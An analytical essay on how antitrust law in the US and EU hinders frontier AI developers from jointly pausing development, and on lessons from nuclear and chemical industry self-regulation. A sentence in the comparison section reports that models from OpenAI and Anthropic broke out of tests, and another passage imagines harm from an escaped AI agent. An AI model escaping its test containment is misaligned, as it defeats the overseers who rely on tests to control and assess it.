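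Courts treat a few kinds of agreement more harshly than others. Price fixing, dividing up a market and restricting output are ordinarily illegal per se, which means that judges do not ask what the agreement did or why the parties made it. A plaintiff mostly has to prove that the agreement existed. Restricting output is included because it works much like price fixing, in that customers pay more or go without when rivals agree to make less.

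A pause looks a lot like an output restriction. The antitrust researcher Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Subscribers would keep paying for an older model when competition would have given them a better one.

Developers could ask a court to apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because college sport cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some rules, though it still struck the limit down. AI developers could hardly argue that their product depends on a safety pause, since they have sold models for years without one. Courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to a kind of agreement they have never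 seen before, such as a safety pause. If several companies agreed to a wait like Anthropic's 14 days, a court might not immediately see an output restriction, because the agreement would limit research rather than sales. But the companies would still have agreed to compete less in improving their products.

The Department of Justice can prosecute an antitrust violation as a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also bring civil cases, as can customers, who collect three times their losses if they win. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, or $2.4 billion a year, and a jury finds that a year's pause cost them a tenth of that amount. The court would triple the $240 million in damages to $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the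 whole sum from any one of the defendants. Under American law, companies currently risk far larger payments for agreeing to slow down than for breaking a promise to do so. California can seek at most $1 million for one breach of a developer's published safety framework.

### Safety as a defence

The companies would reply that they had slowed down to protect people. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public.

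Without examining whether the society's safety claim was true, the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A defendant may therefore argue that its agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the statute, since products as varied as cars, drugs and aircraft parts can kill people.

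This counts against AI companies, because their main reason for a joint pause is that competition pushes each of them to take risks, and the engineers made the same argument about a different product.

A later case gives AI companies a little more room to defend an agreement to slow down. The Justice Department sued the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the eight Ivy League universities for agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students admitted by more than one of them. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court ordered the trial judge to take seriously the claim that the agreement let more poor students attend, partly because that would widen those students' choice of universities. AI companies could similarly argue that a pause gives customers safer models or a market they can trust.

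Felstead thinks a court might also be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. I expect that point to carry less weight in court than outside it. Under the rule of reason, courts count benefits to competition in a market, and someone harmed by an escaped AI agent may not be a customer in that market. Felstead himself stresses the more practical problem that a company's lawyers have to decide whether to risk years of litigation, and even a friendly administration cannot stop states or customers from suing.

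### Two cases about holding back technology

Competitors have jointly delayed a technology before. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce smog. According to the complaint, they shared their patents and agreed that none would install a device before the others. They also told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent suppliers, which triggered a legal requirement for exhaust controls on 1966 cars. The carmakers then found they could meet it with their own equipment.

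The carmakers settled later that year without admitting anything. Under the settlement they had to stop coordinating and license their smog patents to others without charge. Because no court ruled on the agreement, the case is weak as precedent, but the department clearly regarded a joint delay in research as an antitrust violation.

If the allegations were right, the case is also evidence that rivals can keep to a restraint agreement for a decade without a court to enforce it. But the carmakers had little reason to cheat, since few drivers would have paid extra for cleaner exhaust, whereas an AI company that broke a pause might gain a great deal. Outsiders undid the carmakers' delay, and Chinese developers could do the same to a delay agreed by American companies.

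The European Commission went further in July 2021 and fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others. Between 2009 and 2014, the three had held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also let one another know that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so.

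The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before punished a cartel that concerned only technical development. It acted under Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, which covers agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pause on AI training could fall under all four.

In both cases companies held back something that would have protected the public, while a safety pause would hold back something that might endanger it. This difference can matter under European law, because Article 101 exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. In 1999 the Commission let manufacturers with more than 90% of Europe's washing machine sales jointly stop making and importing their least efficient models, and it counted lower pollution among the benefits. A safety pause may therefore have a better chance under EU law than under US law,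 but frontier developers sell in both markets and would need to comply with both sets of laws.

### Four ways to coordinate a pause

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one design in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops working on it and on similar models. Other developers are told of the failure and also stop similar work. Researchers then study the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

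Alaga and Schuett described four versions of this scheme, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, tested against section 1:

- In voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. Felstead sees little risk here, because section 1 applies only to agreements.
- With a mutual auditor, each developer signs its own contract with the same outside auditor, which tests everyone's models and tells everyone when to pause. Independent, objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so the separate contracts may function as a joint restriction.
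- In a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with one another. Felstead considers this the riskiest version, since a court could hold it illegal per se.
- Under pausing requirements, the law orders developers to pause. Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

Every pause that Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have made in 2026 fits the voluntary version. But OpenAI's charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A company may stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead therefore thinks the clause could become an unlawful agreement once OpenAI acts on it.

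Companies that sign separate contracts with a mutual auditor could still be found to have an agreement with one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking each to restrict its films in the same way. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors because each had little reason to comply alone and knew that the others had received the same request. An auditor's clients would know at least as much about one another.

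### How verification creates evidence

Plaintiffs in antitrust cases often struggle to prove that an agreement exists. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot rely on parallel conduct alone. Companies that slow down in parallel are therefore fairly safe legally, though such a slowdown could easily break down.

The companies could make their pause more reliable by notifying one another of failed tests, letting inspectors check that training had stopped, and setting a penalty for cheating. These steps raise q, the chance of catching a cheat in time, or L, what the cheat loses. They also leave messages, inspection reports and written terms for a plaintiff's lawyers to find. Felstead calls this the real quagmire, since the features that make a pause work also establish an unlawful agreement and its terms.

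Antitrust law weakens a private pause even when nobody brings an antitrust suit, because the penalty for breaking the pause might not be enforceable. A company that broke it could tell the court that the contract had been illegal from the start. In the earlier example, a cheat stood to gain 100 and lose 300, so a 25% chance of detection was enough to deter it. If 250 of that 300 is a contractual penalty that no court will enforce, the cheat risks only 50, and the required chance of detection rises to 100/150, or 67%.

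### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, within a week of the companies' statements that month, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

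*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They rely most on what the executives wrote about antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman then said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the request proves the companies understood the legal danger and that going ahead anyway proves intent.

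That reading of the waiver request seems strained, because a company that asks for permission to hold certain conversations may not have held them yet. The endorsements were also so vague that it is hard to say what the companies agreed to. To recover damages, the plaintiffs would have to show that their subscriptions had already become worse, which would be difficult because they sued six days after the essay appeared. But they need to show only a threat of harm to get an injunction.

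The plaintiffs' best evidence is a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. But this was private contact between rivals, and the plaintiffs can demand records of it if the judge lets the case proceed.

Even a weak case can last for years. In 2009 passengers sued Delta and AirTran, whose executives had discussed baggage fees on calls with investors before both airlines introduced the fees. A judge allowed the case to proceed in 2010, and the airlines did not finally win on appeal until 2018. No ruling in *Buist* appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The plaintiffs in that case accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

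### The legal routes to a joint slowdown

Companies that want to coordinate have several options, which differ in how much protection they give, how fast they are, and whether they require anyone to slow down.

| Route | Protection from antitrust claims | Speed | Duty to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or business review letter | Reduces the risk of federal action only | Weeks to months | None |
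| Research-venture statute | Partial, and not for limits on output | Available now for joint research | None |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Strong, within an approved agreement | About five months in 2020 | None, since joining is voluntary |
| Petitioning government | Strong, but only for the petition | Immediate | None |
| Narrow exemption by Congress | As broad as Congress makes it | Probably a year or more | None, unless Congress adds one |
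| Statutory mandate | Full, for what the law requires | Probably a year or more | Yes |

The least demanding option is to ask the antitrust agencies for guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The department can choose to respond quickly, as it did during the pandemic in 2020, when it promised answers within seven days. But a letter would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing, and a later administration could take a different position.

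The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and, if the partners notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies could use the Act to develop tests together, and then each decide alone whether to pause if a model fails. That would be much safer legally than a contract to pause, but each company could ignore the result.

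The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that antitrust law leaves competitors freer to cooperate on safety than the arguments about a waiver imply. He is probably right about testing and sharing information on incidents, but a binding pause is much harder to defend legally.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest among existing laws to allowing competing companies to agree to slow down. It lets the president's officials bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose, and officials attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that act within the approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate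 supplies of masks, medicines and other medical goods. That agreement took effect in August, about five months after work on it began.

Governments have mostly used section 708 to get more of something, such as ships or medical supplies, so using it for a slowdown would be unusual. Officials would have to argue that slower AI development serves national defence, for instance by keeping dangerous agents away from critical infrastructure. That argument is plausible, but this use of section 708 would require a president who wants to slow AI down, and Trump does not. A company could also refuse to join.

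Competing companies don't need anyone's approval to petition the government together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby together even for a law that would hurt their rivals. This protects the employees' statement of July and most of what Amodei and Altman have asked Washington to do. It doesn't protect a slowdown that the companies begin while they wait for the government to respond, and it doesn't always protect pressure on private bodies. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court refused protection to steel companies that had packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep plastic pipes out of its electrical code. AI companies that manipulated a private auditor's standards could expect to be refused protection too.

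Congress could solve the problem directly with an antitrust exemption. Felstead suggests amending the research-venture statute to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with a time limit. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. But Congress had enacted no such exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September.

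An antitrust exemption for AI companies with safety conditions would invite disputes over whether companies had met them, as happened with universities' financial aid agreements. After the Justice Department's case over those agreements, Congress let universities cooperate on aid if they admitted students without regard to their ability to pay. In 2022 former students sued 16 universities, later 17, alleging that some of them had not met this condition. Congress let the exemption lapse that September, and most of the defendants later settled for a total of more than $280 million. Companies relying on an AI exemption would need to know exactly what its conditions were.

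An exemption permits companies to slow down, whereas a mandate requires them to. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers at frontier developers. A mandate to pause would also have to define the capability at which work must stop.

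A state could act without Congress. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to raise their price, because the Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own policy. By the same reasoning, a state could in principle order AI developers to slow down, or approve and supervise an agreement between them. Congress could override such a law, and developers might move the work elsewhere.

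### The request for an exemption

AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They sought more than the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had described in September. The administration called the request "moat-digging", accusing the companies of trying to keep competitors out of their market.

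Others are just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Ferguson might have been more sympathetic than most, since in 2024 he had opposed withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on collaboration.

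Some of the companies' proposals would create more of a "moat" against competitors than others. A pause by only the leading developers would weaken their position, because smaller companies would catch up. Expensive testing rules that apply to everyone could protect the leaders, because small companies can less easily afford them. A joint pause would appeal to a company that cares only about profit for a different reason: the company could spend less on training its next model without worrying that a rival would overtake it.

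Ferguson's complaint is partly fair. A company that obeys a mandate needs no exemption, so asking for both looks odd. But Congress could take years to pass a mandate, and an exemption might cover the time until then. Lawmakers could also test the companies' sincerity by offering an exemption that applies only after a model has failed an independent test, excludes discussion of prices and expires after a year or two. Companies that want only safety should still find such an exemption worth having, though it would be of little use to a cartel.

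### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its frontier models and monitor them, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

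None of those steps requires anyone to slow down. On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. They quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks.

The accord has since become more specific. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as "nonbinding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies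 are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would need people with access to every frontier developer, and the accord's auditors could later be some of those people. But the accord has no rule that a failed audit stops anyone's work. If the companies added such a rule privately, the president's signature would not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of their programme and approved. The Supreme Court answered that such approval gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised it.

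The government can avoid much of this legal difficulty by dealing with each company separately, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptography. Stopping work at an agency's request does not in itself amount to an agreement with rivals, though a company that stops may not know whether its rivals have too.

### States may agree, if their legislatures let them

Governments do not face this antitrust problem when they make agreements with one another. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, openly agree to limit their oil production, which would be a crime if American companies did it. An American trade union sued OPEC under the Sherman Act in 1978, but a federal appeals court refused in 1981 to judge the case because it would have had to rule on how sovereign states manage their own resources. The United States and China could likewise publish an agreement to cap AI training, with inspections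 and penalties, without fear of an antitrust suit.

Rival states would instead face obstacles at home. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and China has not ratified it either. A president can avoid the Senate by making a deal on his own authority, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but his successor can abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018. Either kind of deal would also need a legal order requiring American developers to slow down, and developers that obeyed it would no longer need an antitrust exemption.

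## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a pause, but it leaves them more room to set common safety rules and check that everyone follows them. Under this kind of self-regulation, the companies in an industry write the rules together and pay a body of their own to police them. No company can rewrite these rules alone, the way it can rewrite its own policy, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. But an industry body usually has no legal power to punish its members, whereas state officials can punish anyone who disobeys their regulations.

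The nuclear power and chemical industries each turned to self-regulation after a disaster. It seems to have worked well in American nuclear plants but badly, at least at first, in the American chemical industry.

### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 new plants that utilities cancelled afterwards. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied nuclear power as a model for offshore drilling. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its system has five parts:

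1. Every plant sends INPO the same data, from the condition of its equipment to the number of mishaps, so that INPO can compare plants.
2. Inspectors visit, many of them on loan from other nuclear plants. When they find a gap between a plant's practice and INPO's standards, they record it and its causes, and INPO works with the plant to close it.
3. INPO keeps its assessments confidential from the public but not from the industry's leaders. Once a year, chief executives meet in a closed session and see who ranks best and who ranks worst, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes.
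4. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, uses INPO's inspections when it decides whom to cover and how much to charge, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).
5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant or revoke its licence if the pressure from other companies fails.

INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, its executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

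*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 history of the change in nuclear safety, describes self-regulation as a surprising success, even though INPO's board consists of chief executives whose own plants it inspects, which could encourage leniency. The main reason, reflected in the title, is that an accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant, so each utility had a selfish reason to care how the others ran theirs.

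Peer pressure sometimes needed the backing of a government regulator. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. The company made deep changes only after it had lost the right to run its reactors.

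U.S. reactors have since performed well. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors earned the NRC's top safety grade for 2025. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after 1979, and it has noted that every American operator has belonged to INPO since INPO began, so there are no non-members to compare. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

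Utilities that follow INPO's advice also often earn more, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, as Place told Camacho. A pause on AI would lack this advantage. INPO has never had to persuade its members to produce less electricity for the common good. G, the gain from cheating in the earlier calculation, is small for a nuclear operator and may be negative.

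### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it soon after. Its members had to promise to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. The association could expel a company that broke the codes, but for more than a decade it did not require outside checks on whether companies followed them.

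King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the promise made a difference. They followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business, then compared members with non-members. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than the rest (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

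Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems with self-regulation programmes. The first is adverse selection, because the worst performers have the most to gain from the respectability of membership. The second is moral hazard, because members can reduce their efforts after joining if nobody checks. The third is free riding, because companies outside the programme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

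Comparing members with non-members may mislead if the companies that join are those with growing pollution problems. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted whether a firm would join partly from the characteristics of its other plants, which could influence head office's decision without directly changing pollution at the plant in question. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants of non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The method's weakness is that a firm's other plants might also affect how much it spends on pollution control everywhere, but two quite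 different methods both produced unfavourable results for the programme.

In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. An explosion makes the news and immediately costs the owner money, while slightly higher emissions may go unnoticed for years. Self-regulation may therefore work better against visible accidents than against slow, hidden harm, which a secret training run more closely resembles.

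The association changed its rules after the early criticism. Since 2005 it has required every participant to obtain certification from independent auditors, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King thinks the programme improved, and in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he says his research with Lenox played a direct role. He argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure, such as a threat of government regulation.

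Auditors now visit nearly 1,200 facilities, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). The council reports that its members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2% as more facilities reported them. These emissions figures don't compare members with similar non-members, so they don't show how much the audits achieved. Certification did, however, stop companies from earning the badge by assessing themselves.

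### How AI companies compare

Nuclear operators shared a reputation, and chemical companies did to a lesser extent. AI companies are probably closer to the chemical companies. The European Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke out of tests, so trouble can spread from one developer to another. But developers also compete to look safer than their rivals, and a customer who loses faith in one can switch to another the same day. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral and ranked the others above them. Companies near the top of a public ranking like this can use it in their marketing, whereas INPO shows its rankings only to insiders, who all want the lowest-ranked plant to improve.

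AI companies also disagree about what the standards should measure. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

AI companies have the advantage of being few in number. Only about half a dozen American companies are at or near the frontier, few enough for each to watch all the others. INPO has had about 27 full members, and the chemical industry has well over a thousand companies. But as with any pause among the leaders alone, outsiders could catch up.

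Competition is a bigger obstacle. Most American utilities grew up as regional monopolies, so they could tell a neighbour how to fix a pump without helping a competitor. Developers of new reactors do compete, and they want to protect their designs. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements just so that it could talk to some of them. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers, though another, Oklo, hoped to join in 2026.

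OpenAI would be very unlikely to lend engineers to inspect Anthropic, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to let them in. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid that problem, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September come closest to INPO's inspectors. But evaluators would not create the peer pressure that Rees thought so important unless the companies' leaders also saw one another's results.

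Inspectors also need to know which signs indicate danger. Nuclear engineers have decades of records showing which small failures come before large ones, but AI evaluators often can't tell whether a model has passed a danger threshold. Anthropic has said that it can no longer show that the risk is low, because its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Inspectors with full access to an AI company might therefore still disagree about whether work should stop.

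Finally, frontier developers don't need a licence to train a model, so no regulator can revoke one. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gives two examples of voluntary oversight without a strong regulator behind it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman called "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it during the 2008 financial crisis. Electric utilities persuaded the government to let them manage coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

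Even a good regulator may step back if self-regulation seems to be working. According to Camacho, Nieh has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections could remove some of the pressure that helped create that culture. AI companies would start without such a regulator. The White House accord does not provide one, because it has auditors but no penalties.

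### The Frontier Model Forum and company safety frameworks

AI companies' closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, much as INPO's members exchange lessons. But the founders set up the Forum for research and shared good practice, without inspectors, ratings or a link to insurance, and in that respect it looks more like Responsible Care before 2005.

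Most of the detailed promises are in the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

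These frameworks can spread good practice, but each company writes its own and decides whether it has complied. They can also make a company's restraint depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. The main reason given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid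 slowing development*, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the announcement accompanying the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests for whether a model had crossed a threshold were too inconclusive to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy would eventually have required. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

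Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. There are two situations in which it would delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
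- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

That leaves out the most likely case, in which at least one rival is, or might be, close behind and careless. The second condition is also hard to meet, because one rival that lags on safety evidence or keeps its work private releases Anthropic from the commitment. If five rivals are close to such a model, and each has an independent 80% chance of producing strong evidence of its safety, all five will do so only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

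The company's argument fairly describes a prisoner's dilemma, and admitting that it would not keep the promise was better than leaving it in the policy and breaking it later. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. If rivals share that view, the next promise will do less to reassure them. The new version could still help bring about a restraint agreement. If other developers published matching conditions and agreed on what counts as strong evidence, each could slow down knowing that the others would have to as well. So far Anthropic has shown more restraint than its policy requires, since it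 paused some training in the summer and delayed its next model in November without waiting for any rival.

This did not satisfy its critics. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories argue that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

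*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February change as evidence that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy. Anthropic did weaken the policy, but the statement is wrong to say it did so "quietly", since the company published its reasons the same day. The statement shows that dropping a promise can damage a company's reputation, but the damage fell on the company that had made the clearest promise and not on rivals that had never promised as much. A developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to promise little. INPO avoids this problem by holding every member to the same standards.

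### Peer review across borders

In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and fallout spread across Europe. Three years later, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to extend INPO's system of peer review abroad. No government has authority over all of WANO's members, so WANO offers a test of whether peer review can work without that authority.

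Self-regulation in nuclear power has in some ways worked well. The encyclopedia entry *World Association of Nuclear Operators* puts WANO's membership at more than 130 organisations, running about 460 reactors. WANO made its first review in Hungary in 1992, and by 2010 it had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once. Place told Gallier that staff working through WANO's Atlanta centre visit an advanced reactor at Shidao Bay in China several times a year. American and Chinese engineers can evidently inspect sensitive technology together while their governments compete. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre but stayed in the association.

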